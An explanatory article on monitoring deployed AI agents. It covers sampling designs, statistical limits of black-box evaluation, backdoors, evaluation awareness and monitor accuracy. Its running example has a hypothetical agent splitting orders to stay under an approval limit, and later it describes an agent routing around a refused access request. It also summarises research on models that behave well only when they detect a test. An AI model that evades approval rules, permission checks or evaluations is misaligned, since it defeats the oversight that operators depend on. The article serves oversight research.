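# Methods for monitoring the behaviour of deployed AI agents across varying contexts

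## What it means to observe an agent across settings

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools to act on its surroundings, for example by searching files, running code, sending messages or spending money. Monitoring an agent means keeping a record of what it does in use and reviewing enough of that record to describe its behaviour. This is difficult because behaviour can change with the task, the tools, the permissions and the people around the agent, so what a tester saw before release may not hold afterwards. The people who run agents can rarely read more than a small part of the record, and most cannot read the model's internal state. Methods for working under these limits come partly from statistics and partly from the sciences of animal and human behaviour.

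### One instruction in three settings

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to "order ten replacement pump seals at the lowest total price". The company first tries the agent in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, where it searches a mock shop with forty invented listings and the payment tool returns a confirmation without moving any money. In the company's live systems, the agent gets the same instruction but works with a list of approved suppliers, a real budget, and a manager who must approve any order above 500 euros. On the open web, the agent reads pages written by strangers. It finds advertisements, ratings of doubtful origin, shops that require an account, and perhaps text planted to redirect agents.

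The model and the wording of the instruction are the same in all three settings, but almost everything else differs. The agent has a fake payment call in one setting and a working credit card in another. It interacts with nobody in the sandbox, with a manager in the company, and potentially with anyone on the web. The mock shop may also look fake, and a model can sometimes recognise that it is probably in a test (researchers call this evaluation awareness). The task also changes somewhat, since finding the cheapest of forty honest listings is a search problem, while finding the cheapest genuine seal on the web is partly a matter of spotting fraud.

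Now suppose the seals cost 60 euros each, and in live use the agent sometimes places two orders of five where a single order of ten would have gone to the manager for approval. Nobody saw this in the sandbox, which had no spending limit. The agent had no reason to split orders there, so its clean record doesn't show whether it would split them under a limit.

### Terms

The *deployment context* is everything around the model that can vary between uses: task, instructions, tools, permissions, users, software wrapper and signs of being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", the wrapper code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, stores the state and runs the loop until the task is done. It mentions a case from Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which extra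 reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. So an observer who writes "this model does X" has usually watched the model in one particular wrapper. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), a paper on behavioural testing, goes further and treats the "agent-in-environment" as the thing to evaluate.

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of one agent run: the inputs, the reasoning text where it is available, the tool calls and their results. A *monitor* is any person, rule or model that watches an agent's activity during or after a run. A rule that flags two orders to one supplier within an hour is a monitor, and so is an accountant who reads the purchase log on Fridays. An *audit* is a careful human review of a selected trajectory, and its verdict serves as the reference answer. Audits are slow, so many organisations also use a *judge*, a language model that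 labels or scores trajectories instead of a human reviewer. Judges make mistakes too, and organisations can measure how often only by comparing their output with audit verdicts.

*Black-box observation* means observing only a system's inputs and outputs, without access to its internal state. Outsiders have long had to study commercial systems this way. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the public can often observe only inputs and outputs, and that even the source code may not be enough to predict what a system will do. A company that runs its own agent can also see the tool logs and sometimes the reasoning text, but it may still know nothing about the model's internals.

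### Three questions about one split order

An auditor who finds the split order can ask whether the agent really split it, how often the agent splits orders in each context, and whether the context causes the difference. Each of these questions needs its own study design.

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a behaviour occurred. The auditor needs the whole trajectory and a definition that another reader could apply. For split orders, the definition is that the agent responds to one instruction by placing several orders for the same item with the same supplier, each under the limit but together over it. The auditor must first rule out ordinary explanations, such as the supplier selling at most five seals per order. It is much harder to establish that an agent never does something, because no number of trajectories without the behaviour can rule it out. If an auditor draws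 200 runs at random and finds no split orders, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

What prompted the behaviour also matters. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. An agent that splits orders when a tester tells it to has shown the capability, but a monitor usually cares about whether it does so unprompted.

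The *prevalence* of a behaviour is the share of trajectories in a stated population that show it. This share depends on the population chosen, which might be all purchasing runs or only those totalling more than 500 euros. How trajectories are selected for review also affects the share that reviewers observe. If they read only the runs that a rule flagged, split orders may be far more common in those runs than in general use.

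A behaviour can be more prevalent in one setting than another because the tasks differ, even if the setting itself has no effect. Suppose the company adds the 500-euro limit to its sandbox, compares 1,000 runs there with 1,000 live runs, and finds split orders in 1% of the sandbox runs and 6% of the live runs. Only 100 of the sandbox orders exceeded 500 euros, compared with 600 of the live orders. The agent split a tenth of these large orders in both settings, producing 10 split orders in the sandbox and 60 in the live runs. The difference in prevalence therefore comes entirely from order size.

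Let $Y=1$ for a trajectory that shows the behaviour and let $C$ be the context. Prevalence in context $c$ is $P(Y=1 \mid C=c)$. The causal question compares $P(Y=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(C=c))$ for different values of $c$, where "do" means that the experimenter set the context instead of finding it already paired with certain kinds of order. To make this comparison, the experimenter runs the same orders in both settings, or assigns orders to settings at random, and runs each one several times. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a language model's output can change with word order or a comma in the prompt, and can differ between runs of an identical prompt, so one run per setting is not enough to distinguish an effect of context from random variation.

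Cherep and colleagues describe a tool from their earlier work that comes close to this for shopping agents. It intercepts pages from a web shop and changes the price, rating, nudge or user profile before the agent sees them. If the agent then chooses differently, the researchers can attribute the difference to the factor they changed. The agents they tested were far more sensitive to all of these signals than human shoppers were. The experiments show that these features affect agents' choices, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

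### Describing first, explaining later

Behavioural scientists study agents roughly as they study animals or people. They record what the agent does and under what conditions, look for recurring acts, and wait to explain the behaviour until their description is good enough to test an explanation. They study agents this way because an agent's internals are often inaccessible or too complicated to predict from, and because its behaviour depends on surroundings that inspecting the model alone would not reveal.

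In 2019, Rahwan and 22 co-authors proposed a science of "machine behaviour" modelled on ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Their "AI agents" were a broad class that included credit scoring and trading algorithms, since agents built on language models hardly existed yet. They borrowed four questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. Applied to an agent's behaviour, these would be what in the agent and its surroundings triggers it, how the agent acquired it, what purpose it serves for the people and institutions that use the agent (useful behaviours tend to get copied), and which earlier design choices it stems from. Rahwan and colleagues also distinguished comparisons between machines in one condition from comparisons of one machine across conditions. Monitoring across contexts needs the second kind. The methods they named were randomised experiments, causal inference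 from observational data, and descriptive statistics on populations.

A behavioural approach can go badly wrong, as it did in the 1960s and 1970s, when several teams reported that apes had learned sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers recorded such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously cueing the answers, and funding for the field collapsed after he published. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, use this history to warn researchers who look for "scheming", in which AI systems covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. They do not dismiss the risk, but they ask for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions,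 clearer theories and less mentalistic language.

Much the same advice applies to monitoring. A second auditor can check the statement "The agent placed two orders of five, forty seconds apart", whereas "The agent evaded its spending limit" includes a theory about why it did so. A monitor may need to act on the worrying interpretation before anyone has tested it, but the record should keep that interpretation separate from the observed behaviour.

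Plain description needs a shared vocabulary, and little of one existed until recently. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. It has 10 actions (among them planning, retrieval, evaluating and executing), 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. In a small test, two of the researchers independently coded 20 new sentences and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. The team then had a language model label 100 trajectories from each of three agents. Executing made up 29.5% of the labelled passages for SWE-Agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, although both repair software. The researchers caution that different workflows and different samples of issues may explain the gap. These figures are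 shares of passages, so they do not measure prevalence in the sense above.

One might ask why anyone should bother with the acts if the outcome is fine. Cherep and colleagues answer with a short formal argument. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score that an agent with policy $\pi$ gets on some outcome measure, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be a property that matters but that the score does not directly measure, such as respect for approval rules. If two agents exist with

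$$M(\pi_A)=M(\pi_B) \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(\pi_A)\neq\phi(\pi_B),$$

then $M$ does not identify $\phi$. An agent that splits the order and an agent that asks the manager both deliver ten seals at the lowest price. A behavioural test is a further measure $B$, computed from trajectories, which differs whenever $\phi$ differs. As a definition this is clear, but it sets a goal that is hard to verify, because someone who wants to show that $B$ has this property needs an independent way to find out $\phi$. They add that reading a handful of trajectories after training, which careful engineers already do, is unsystematic and prone to confirmation bias.

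### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) apply the 2019 proposal to language-model agents in a survey of existing work. They define an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve certain goals. They argue that researchers should study what agents do in practice by observing behaviour, designing interventions to test hypotheses, and interpreting the results with theory. They group the influences on a single agent into intrinsic attributes, environmental constraints and feedback from earlier behaviour, and write that "the model is to behavior what the brain is to action". Much of their evidence on individual agents comes from psychological tests, games and simulations. It supports the claim that context matters, but is less informative about agents with real permissions.

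*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, July 2026) gives the most demanding definition of agent behaviour so far. It limits the term to context-sensitive, goal-directed actions that unfold over time, adapt to feedback and have consequences for human social systems. The behaviour must also be interactive, meaning that the agent and the people and institutions around it influence each other, and attributable, meaning that someone could in principle trace it to the mechanisms that generate it, even if those are only partly observable. A single answer to a single query counts only if it is part of a longer task or a consequential setting.

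Read strictly, the requirement that behaviour have consequences would exclude many sandbox runs, but a monitor who wants to compare the sandbox with live use has to count both. Gao and colleagues give a simpler definition that works better for this comparison. They define runtime behaviour as the observable actions an agent takes during execution.

Observers can trace a pattern of behaviour to its likely source by changing the agent's prompts, roles, objectives and constraints. A pattern that persists through these changes probably comes from the foundational layer (architecture, memory, perception, representation), while one that shifts with them probably comes from the layer that modulates how those capacities are expressed. With the purchasing agent, an observer would vary the role, the limit and the wrapper and see whether the splitting continues.

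This seems a sensible first step, but it can only show that a pattern persists across the contexts someone thought to try. The two layers also overlap. The 2026 framework puts the context window, the text a model can take in at once, under foundational memory, but also lists context length among the resources that modulate behaviour, so a fault that appears only in long runs would fit either layer. Zhang and colleagues offer the scheme as a perspective, without an experiment of their own, and leave it to later work to establish how to make the attribution in practice.

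### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about agents comes in several kinds, and few of them can answer all three questions.

| Kind of evidence | Did it occur? | How often in each context? | Does context cause the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical result | No | Sets limits on the error of an estimate | States what an observer must assume |
| Simulation | No | Tests an estimation method against a known answer | Tests an analysis in the same way |
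| Controlled experiment | Yes, under test conditions | For those conditions only | Yes, for the feature varied |
| Observational study of use | Yes | Yes, if the selection of trajectories is known | Only with further assumptions |
| Incident report | Yes | No | Suggests causes to test |
| Expert interviews | Second-hand | Rough impressions | Suggest causes to test |
| Repeated measurements | Yes | Yes, over time | Only if observers log what else changed |

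Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish such behavioural evidence from evidence at two deeper levels. Representational evidence concerns what information a model's internal activations encode, and mechanistic evidence concerns whether the model uses that information. They regard mechanistic evidence as the strongest support for claims about a model's internal workings, but gathering it requires access to the model's weights, which confines most of this work to small models and narrow tasks. Their survey of research on capacities such as world models and self-knowledge found little behavioural evidence for agents studied in interaction, and almost no evidence at the other two levels.

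## What mathematics says about judging a system from its outputs

Judging an agent only by its inputs and outputs means assuming that the runs observed resemble those that were not. That assumption can fail badly if the agent's behaviour depends on a condition that is rare in testing but common in live use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how large the resulting error can be.

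### A hidden condition

Suppose the purchasing agent splits any order that exceeds an approval limit, and otherwise behaves exactly like an agent that never splits orders. The testers have not thought of approval limits, but one sandbox task in 10,000 includes one because someone pasted a real instruction into the test set. In deployment, one order in five exceeds a limit.

Srivastava writes the output for an input $x$ as $g(x,z)$, where $z$ is a hidden switch that equals 1 if $x$ meets the condition and 0 if it does not. The other symbols are:

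- $\varepsilon$, the highest probability that a test input meets the condition (here 0.0001)
- $\delta$, the lowest probability that a deployed input meets it (here 0.2)
- $m$, the number of tests, which the evaluator draws independently from the test distribution
- $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, the average loss (a harm score between 0 and 1) with the switch off and on, and $L=|\ell_1-\ell_0|$, the gap between them
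- $R$, the deployment risk, meaning the average loss in live use, and $\hat R$, the evaluator's estimate of it

In a safe system the switch never turns on, so the risk is $\ell_0$. The unsafe system's risk differs from this by at least $\delta L$, which is 0.2 if a split order counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0. The argument doesn't require the agent to be deceptive, since an ordinary gap in test coverage has the same effect.

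### Why the tests miss it

For an evaluator who draws test inputs at random, Srivastava proves that

$$\inf_{\hat R}\;\sup_{\theta}\; E\,\bigl|\hat R - R(\theta)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m ,$$

where $\theta$ is either the safe or the unsafe system. The evaluator picks the best possible method of estimation (the infimum) and then faces whichever system gives that method the larger average error (the supremum).

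The proof rests on the case where all $m$ tests miss the condition. Each test misses it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so all of them do with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The two systems then look exactly alike, and the evaluator has no basis for giving them different estimates. But their true risks are at least $\delta L$ apart, so no single estimate is close to both. A standard inequality due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam converts this gap into a bound on the average error, with the factor of 1/4. The factor is conservative, since even an evaluator who ran no tests and guessed the midpoint between the two risks would be off by only $\delta L/2$.

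With the numbers above and 1,000 tests, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is about 0.90 and the bound is about 0.045, when the true risk is either 0 or 0.2. More reviewers or better statistics would not help, because the outputs don't contain the missing information.

### Thirty thousand tests or fifteen live runs

To have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once, the evaluator needs enough tests $m$ that $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le 0.05$, or roughly $m = 3/\varepsilon$. If the rate in testing is $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that means about 30,000 tests. In live use, where the rate is $\delta=0.2$, 14 runs are enough.

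This is a strong argument for watching real use. Live runs come from the population that matters, so an observer doesn't have to guess which conditions will be important. However, the discovery comes late, because the three or so split orders in fifteen live runs will be real orders.

The figure of 15 is also correct only if reviewers recognise every split order they see. If they recognise half of them, the effective rate falls to 0.1 and they need 29 runs. If they recognise one in ten, they need 149.

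The original difficulty returns when a context is rare in deployment too. Suppose only one small subsidiary has approval limits, it accounts for 0.1% of all live runs, and the agent splits a fifth of the orders there. The company-wide rate is then 0.0002, and a reviewer who picks live runs at random needs about 15,000. A reviewer who knows to look at the subsidiary still needs only 15. So live observation helps most when the observer can find the unusual contexts.

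Clean results differ in value for the same reason. If an observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, 1,000 clean sandbox runs lower the probability that it is unsafe only from 50% to 47.5%. With perfect recognition, 15 clean live runs would instead lower it from 50% to 3.4%.

A safety test that finds no harmful answers is good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Kaur (2026) shows this for safety benchmarks in general in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an industry preprint from APIsec Research Labs. The calculation supposes that a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and compares the hypothesis that its harm rate is $p$ with the hypothesis that it is $p/2$. If $p$ is 1%, the clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. The factor is only 1.3 if $p$ is 0.1%, and practically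 1 if $p$ is 0.001%.

Besides running more prompts, evaluators can strengthen the evidence about a model's safety with a red-team campaign, a deliberate attempt to provoke harm. In an illustrative case of Kaur's, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

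### Choosing the tests cleverly

So far the evaluator has drawn tests blindly. A good tester would adapt, following up on odd answers and searching where trouble seems likely. Srivastava constructs a case in which this does not help. The hidden condition is scattered over the inputs as if at random, so no earlier answer gives a clue to where it lies, and every query has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting it. The worst-case average error is then at least

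$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound contains $\varepsilon$ and not $\delta$ because the scattering makes deployed inputs, on average, as likely as test inputs to meet the condition. That probability is $\varepsilon$, so the safe and unsafe systems differ in risk by only $\varepsilon L$. In the example, the bound is at most 0.000025. An evaluator who ran no tests and declared every such system safe would be wrong by about 0.0001 on average. The theorem shows that a tester cannot find a well-scattered condition by choosing inputs cleverly, but it doesn't show that a large deployment risk can stay hidden from an adaptive tester. The paper's abstract gives a much stronger adaptive bound, $\delta L/16$, which the paper's theorems do not establish.

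Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large risk that even an adaptive tester cannot find. The construction relies on functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever controls the deployment holds the key and can make every live input meet the condition that triggers the bad behaviour. A tester without the key cannot build such an input in any realistic amount of time and does no better than guessing. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions and requires that the tester cannot compute the function even in its easy direction. Srivastava acknowledges that it fails otherwise. The tester must also have no access to live use, because anyone with the deployment logs could replay a single live input and see the bad behaviour at once.

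Detecting the condition at the moment it occurs is a separate problem, which *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models as a game. An attacker alters a function so that its output changes on one special input but on almost no others. A defender then receives an input and must decide whether it is the special one. The defender has a chance because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen special input. If the function is a decision tree of moderate size, the defender can win efficiently, and winning is easier than learning the function. No efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, given a strong cryptographic assumption. Large neural networks are more like general circuits than decision trees, but this doesn't show that the condition is as hard to detect in any actual network.

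### When one run is not enough

Some behaviours cannot be detected from the run in which they occur. If an agent with a limit on order size places two orders of five, the log may look the same whether or not the agent would have placed one order of ten without the limit. Finding out would require repeating the run without the limit.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts a ceiling on what any monitor can achieve from a single run. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records from acceptable runs and $P_1$ the distribution of records from violating runs. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the violating runs it blocks and the acceptable runs it approves, and it obeys

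$$\text{balanced accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

At a distance of 0, even a perfect reader of transcripts scores 50%, no better than chance. A second run overcomes this limit, but one pair is rarely enough because runs vary randomly. To detect a difference of size $a$ between two contexts, an observer needs on the order of $1/a^2$ runs in each, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

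Xu also tested how close real monitors come to the ceiling. Nine language models judged whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while the models averaged 60.9%. In a comparison of two prompts, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Asking them to imagine a second run left them at chance (50.4%), but giving them an actual second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two brought them to 90.0%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may do better. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a monitor will recognise a bad output just because it has the evidence to do so.

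Comparing two runs also requires choosing which parts of the output to compare. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field but only 1.4% of the leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of the clean traffic.

### What internal access adds

An observer who can read the model's internal state might look for the switch itself. Srivastava models this with a probe, a classifier that reads the internal state and guesses whether $z$ is 1. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of "on" cases that the probe gets right and $\alpha_0$ the share of "off" cases. Its quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If the probe flags a share $\hat q$ of live runs, the corrected estimate of how often the condition occurs is

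$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_0=0.95$ and $\alpha_1=0.80$, if a probe flags 23% of runs, the estimated true share is 24%. Srivastava derives a sample size on the order of $1/(\gamma^2a^2)$ for estimating the deployment risk to within an error $a$. A probe with $\gamma=0.75$ therefore needs nearly twice as many runs as a perfect one, and a probe with $\gamma=0.2$ needs 25 times as many.

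The probe theorem, unlike the black-box theorems, lets the observer sample live runs, so the absence of $\varepsilon$, the rarity of the condition in testing, from this formula does not by itself show that internal access has a decisive advantage. An outside observer who could sample live runs and recognise bad outputs would also need on the order of $1/a^2$ runs. A probe is more useful when the output looks innocent, or when someone wants a warning before the agent acts. Its error rates must also be known and must hold in live use, and it is hard to measure how often a probe catches a condition nobody has yet seen.

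Part of the theorem also fails as written. Besides correcting the frequency of the condition, Srivastava corrects the estimated losses with a formula that is supposed to be unbiased. Suppose the condition occurs in 20% of runs, the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the condition is present, and the true loss is 1 with the condition and 0 without it. The formula then estimates the loss with the condition as about 0.78 instead of 1. The frequency correction is sound and could be used alone.

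Full access to a model does not guarantee that hidden behaviour will be found either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in certain models so that no efficient inspector will find it, even with a complete description of the model.

### From the worst case to ordinary systems

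Srivastava posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026. It has only one version and lists no journal or conference. The central passive bound uses a standard argument and is easy to check. Other parts are rougher, and one proof still includes abandoned attempts and a correction to the theorem it is meant to prove.

More importantly, real agents may not resemble the model. Srivastava states that the constructions are worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The theorems also assume that the unsafe system is indistinguishable from the safe one whenever the condition is absent, but real unsafe systems may show small differences even then. If the order-splitting agent also did something slightly odd in 1% of ordinary sandbox runs, and testers recognised it, they would need about 300 tests to see it once instead of 30,000. Srivastava claims to cover such leakage,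 but the relevant proposition only reduces the difference between the two systems when the condition is present and keeps them identical otherwise.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each query in a small test set elicits a bad behaviour. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of queries in deployment. This can work if the risk rises gradually across queries and past queries resemble future ones. The method has nothing to extrapolate from if the behaviour depends on a switch that is completely off in every tested query.

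Testers can also do much better if they know the contexts in advance. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a peer-reviewed paper, study an evaluator who wants the average loss in each of $k$ known contexts, to within an error $a$ and with a failure probability of at most $\eta$. The evaluator draws tests from one shared pool and weights each result by how much more common that case is in a given context than in the pool. The number of tests needed is on the order of

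$$\frac{(1+V)\log(k/\eta)}{a^2},$$

where $V$ measures how poorly the best shared pool covers the contexts. It is 0 if all contexts are identical and $k-1$ if they have no cases in common. This result needs no assumption about how the model works inside. It does require the evaluator to know how often each kind of case occurs in each context, which is exactly what the testers of the purchasing agent lacked.

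Wu and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about using tests to support claims that a system never fails. A system whose input is 40 yes-or-no values has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. They argue that even 270 million tests of such a system cannot reliably determine the number of failing inputs to within 500, because the failures may all be in one small untested block. An error of that size is a negligible share of all inputs, so this does not conflict with the result on average losses.

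Claims about an agent's dispositions face a related problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model has evaluation awareness, good behaviour in tests is compatible with several dispositions, some of which would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the same intent came without that signal. Because the model was deliberately constructed, it is not evidence of how common such models are, and Santos-Grueiro stresses that behavioural tests remain informative about the conditions they cover. An Alignment Forum post, *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, argues that alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably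 tell them from deployment.

A model update can make even a thorough record of live behaviour out of date. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that black-box tests cannot distinguish a model that will stay well behaved after an update from one that will misbehave after a single harmless-looking update. The researchers built language models that passed standard tests but became severely misaligned after one such update. These too were constructed cases, but they give an observer good reason to log every model update and to check that runs from before and after it are comparable before pooling them.

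### Is advanced AI "unmonitorable"?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *On monitorability of AI* (2024) that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems accurately enough to predict certain capabilities before they appear. His reasons include the unpredictability of these systems, the limits of human understanding, and the possibility that new abilities can emerge without warning.

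This argument is mainly conceptual. It has no counterpart to $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ or $m$, so nobody can use it to calculate how many runs to review or how large an error to expect. It is a good reason to reject any promise that a monitor will predict everything a system might become able to do, and the results of Srivastava and of Wu and colleagues support a similar conclusion about tests that must rule out every failure.

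Yampolskiy's argument is about prediction, however, and much of monitoring is noticing what an agent has already done. Even if some capabilities are unforeseeable, a reviewer may still notice a split order in a purchase log, and a company may still be able to estimate how often its agent splits orders this month. In the earlier example, the testers could not foresee the behaviour from 1,000 sandbox runs, but a reviewer who could recognise it would probably find it within 15 live runs.

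## Event-driven sampling: deciding when to record and review

Reviewers who pick live runs at random soon see common behaviours, but they may read for weeks without finding a rare one. They can instead wait for a sign of trouble and read the run in which it appears. A *trigger* is an observable event that causes a monitor to record more detail or send a run for review. *Event-driven sampling* means choosing what to look at because a trigger occurred, rather than by the clock or at random. Researchers studying animal and human behaviour used it long before AI agents existed, and they worked out fairly precisely which questions it can answer.

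### Rules for watching animals

Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, compared the ways field workers sample the behaviour of animals in groups. She started from the premise that anyone who cannot record everything is sampling, often without realising they have made a choice, and that each kind of sample can be used to answer only certain questions.

The most common method, which Altmann called *ad libitum* sampling, was to write down whatever was easiest to see or seemed interesting. If such notes contain more fights by males than by females, males may fight more, or their fights may be easier to notice. Someone who browses agent logs for odd-looking runs has the same problem. Altmann suspected this kind of bias in her own data, where baboons seemed unusually sociable around midday. The observers may have been more willing to take a break when little was happening, and so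 recorded the livelier middays.

Other researchers tried to correct for this by measuring how often each animal was in view. Altmann argued that this correction can even increase the bias. For example, a subordinate male might be in view as often as a dominant one but mate only where nobody can see him.

The alternative is to fix the rules in advance. Bateson's *Recording methods* separates sampling rules (which subjects to watch, and when) from recording rules (how to write down what they do). Both take up an animal observer's attention, but a program can often record every run of an AI agent with little effort, so reviewers' time is the scarce resource.

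Continuous recording gives the most complete data. In what Altmann called focal-animal sampling, an observer follows one animal for a set period, notes every act of the specified kinds, and logs how long the animal was in view. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents similarly. They ran thirteen copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each on a simulated island, without an assigned task, and stored the state of the world, the transcripts and the agents' memory files. They listed activities from replays and had a language model label the transcripts accordingly. With complete records, they could also check the agents' notes against what had happened. All eight agents that noted climbing the island's tallest point had reached it. The labels are less certain than the records because they depend on the labelling model and the list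 of activities.

Observers can also record at fixed intervals. In Altmann's instantaneous sampling, an observer records what an animal is doing at preset moments to measure the share of time it spends in each activity. A snapshot of all agents every ten minutes would show how many are waiting for approval, but it would almost never catch a refused request, which takes a fraction of a second. A fixed schedule may also coincide with something periodic, such as a nightly batch of orders. Sampling at random times avoids this. According to MATILDA's *ILD collection methods*, a guide from Utrecht University, random times also prevent participants in studies of people from anticipating the next measurement and adjusting their behaviour to it.

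A random sample also depends on the list it comes from. Altmann noticed that choosing at random among interactions in progress favours long ones, and that choosing among their beginnings avoids this bias. If half of an agent's runs take one minute and half take nine, about 90% of the runs in progress at any moment are long ones. To estimate prevalence, a reviewer should therefore sample from a list of all runs, not just those in progress at a particular moment.

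Altmann criticised one-zero sampling, in which the observer records only whether an act occurred at least once in an interval. Prevalence, measured as a share of runs, works the same way, because a run with ten split orders counts the same as a run with one. This is fine for estimating how many runs need attention, but it can mislead when comparing contexts. If an agent splits 1% of orders at random, a split will appear in 1% of its one-order runs and 18% of its twenty-order runs. Auditors may agree well on such yes-or-no scores, but Altmann warned that agreement is easier partly because the scores contain less information.

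### Reports made when something happens

Sequence sampling is the closest thing to a trigger in Altmann's guide. The observer starts recording when an interaction begins and stops when it ends. This yields many interactions with little idle time and shows how they unfold.

Psychologists use a similar method in diary studies. Wheeler and Reis's *Self‐Recording of Everyday Life Events* distinguishes three schedules for participants' reports: at regular intervals (interval-contingent), when a device signals them (signal-contingent), or whenever a defined event occurs (event-contingent). A guide in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, recommends event-contingent reports especially for estimating an event's prevalence. That might seem to make triggers a good way to measure prevalence too.

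Event-driven sampling works in a diary study because the event that prompts the report is the one the researcher wants to count. In a smoking study, for example, a participant who reports each cigarette as they light it provides a full count. With agents, the trigger is usually only a clue to the behaviour of interest. A log may contain every refused request without showing how often an agent misused access it already had.

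| Method | What a reviewer can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | Counts, durations and order of events | Someone still has to read or label the record |
| Fixed intervals | Share of time in each state | Misses brief events and may coincide with a cycle |
| Random sampling of runs | Prevalence, with a known margin of error | Finds few rare cases |
| Event-driven sampling | How flagged cases unfold, and prevalence among flagged runs | Gives no information about unflagged runs |

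These methods can be combined. Altmann sometimes noted a baboon's nearest neighbours every five or ten minutes while recording its behaviour continuously, and also logged conspicuous events in the whole group. A company can likewise use a trigger and a random sample at the same time.

### A protocol for refused access

Suppose the purchasing agent asks for a supplier's contract, gets an "access denied" error, and then opens a copy in a colleague's shared folder. This might be a sensible workaround or a breach of the company's rules. The company could look for such cases in five steps, using "access denied, then another route tried" as a trigger.

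1. Define the event so that a program can detect it. For example, a tool returns a permission error, and within the next ten tool calls of the same run the agent requests the same content through a different tool, account or address. Repeating the identical request does not count. The definition leaves out the agent's reasons, which are for the auditor to judge.

2. Attach the deployment context and the model version, and note whether the run was live. The log should also count every refusal, including those after which the agent gave up. Forty workarounds after 400 refusals point to a much stronger tendency than forty after 4,000. Altmann drew the same distinction for animals, between how often an act occurs per hour and how often it follows a given event.

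3. Keep what came before and after. An animal observer who wants to see an interaction from its beginning has to anticipate it, but a program can hold recent log entries in temporary storage and save them when the trigger fires. The earlier entries may show that a user told the agent to look in the shared folder. The later ones show whether the second attempt worked and whether the agent mentioned it to anyone.

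4. Choose the review rate. If the trigger flags 2,000 runs and the auditors have time for 900, a random number generator should pick the 900. Taking the newest or most alarming ones would turn the review back into *ad libitum* sampling.

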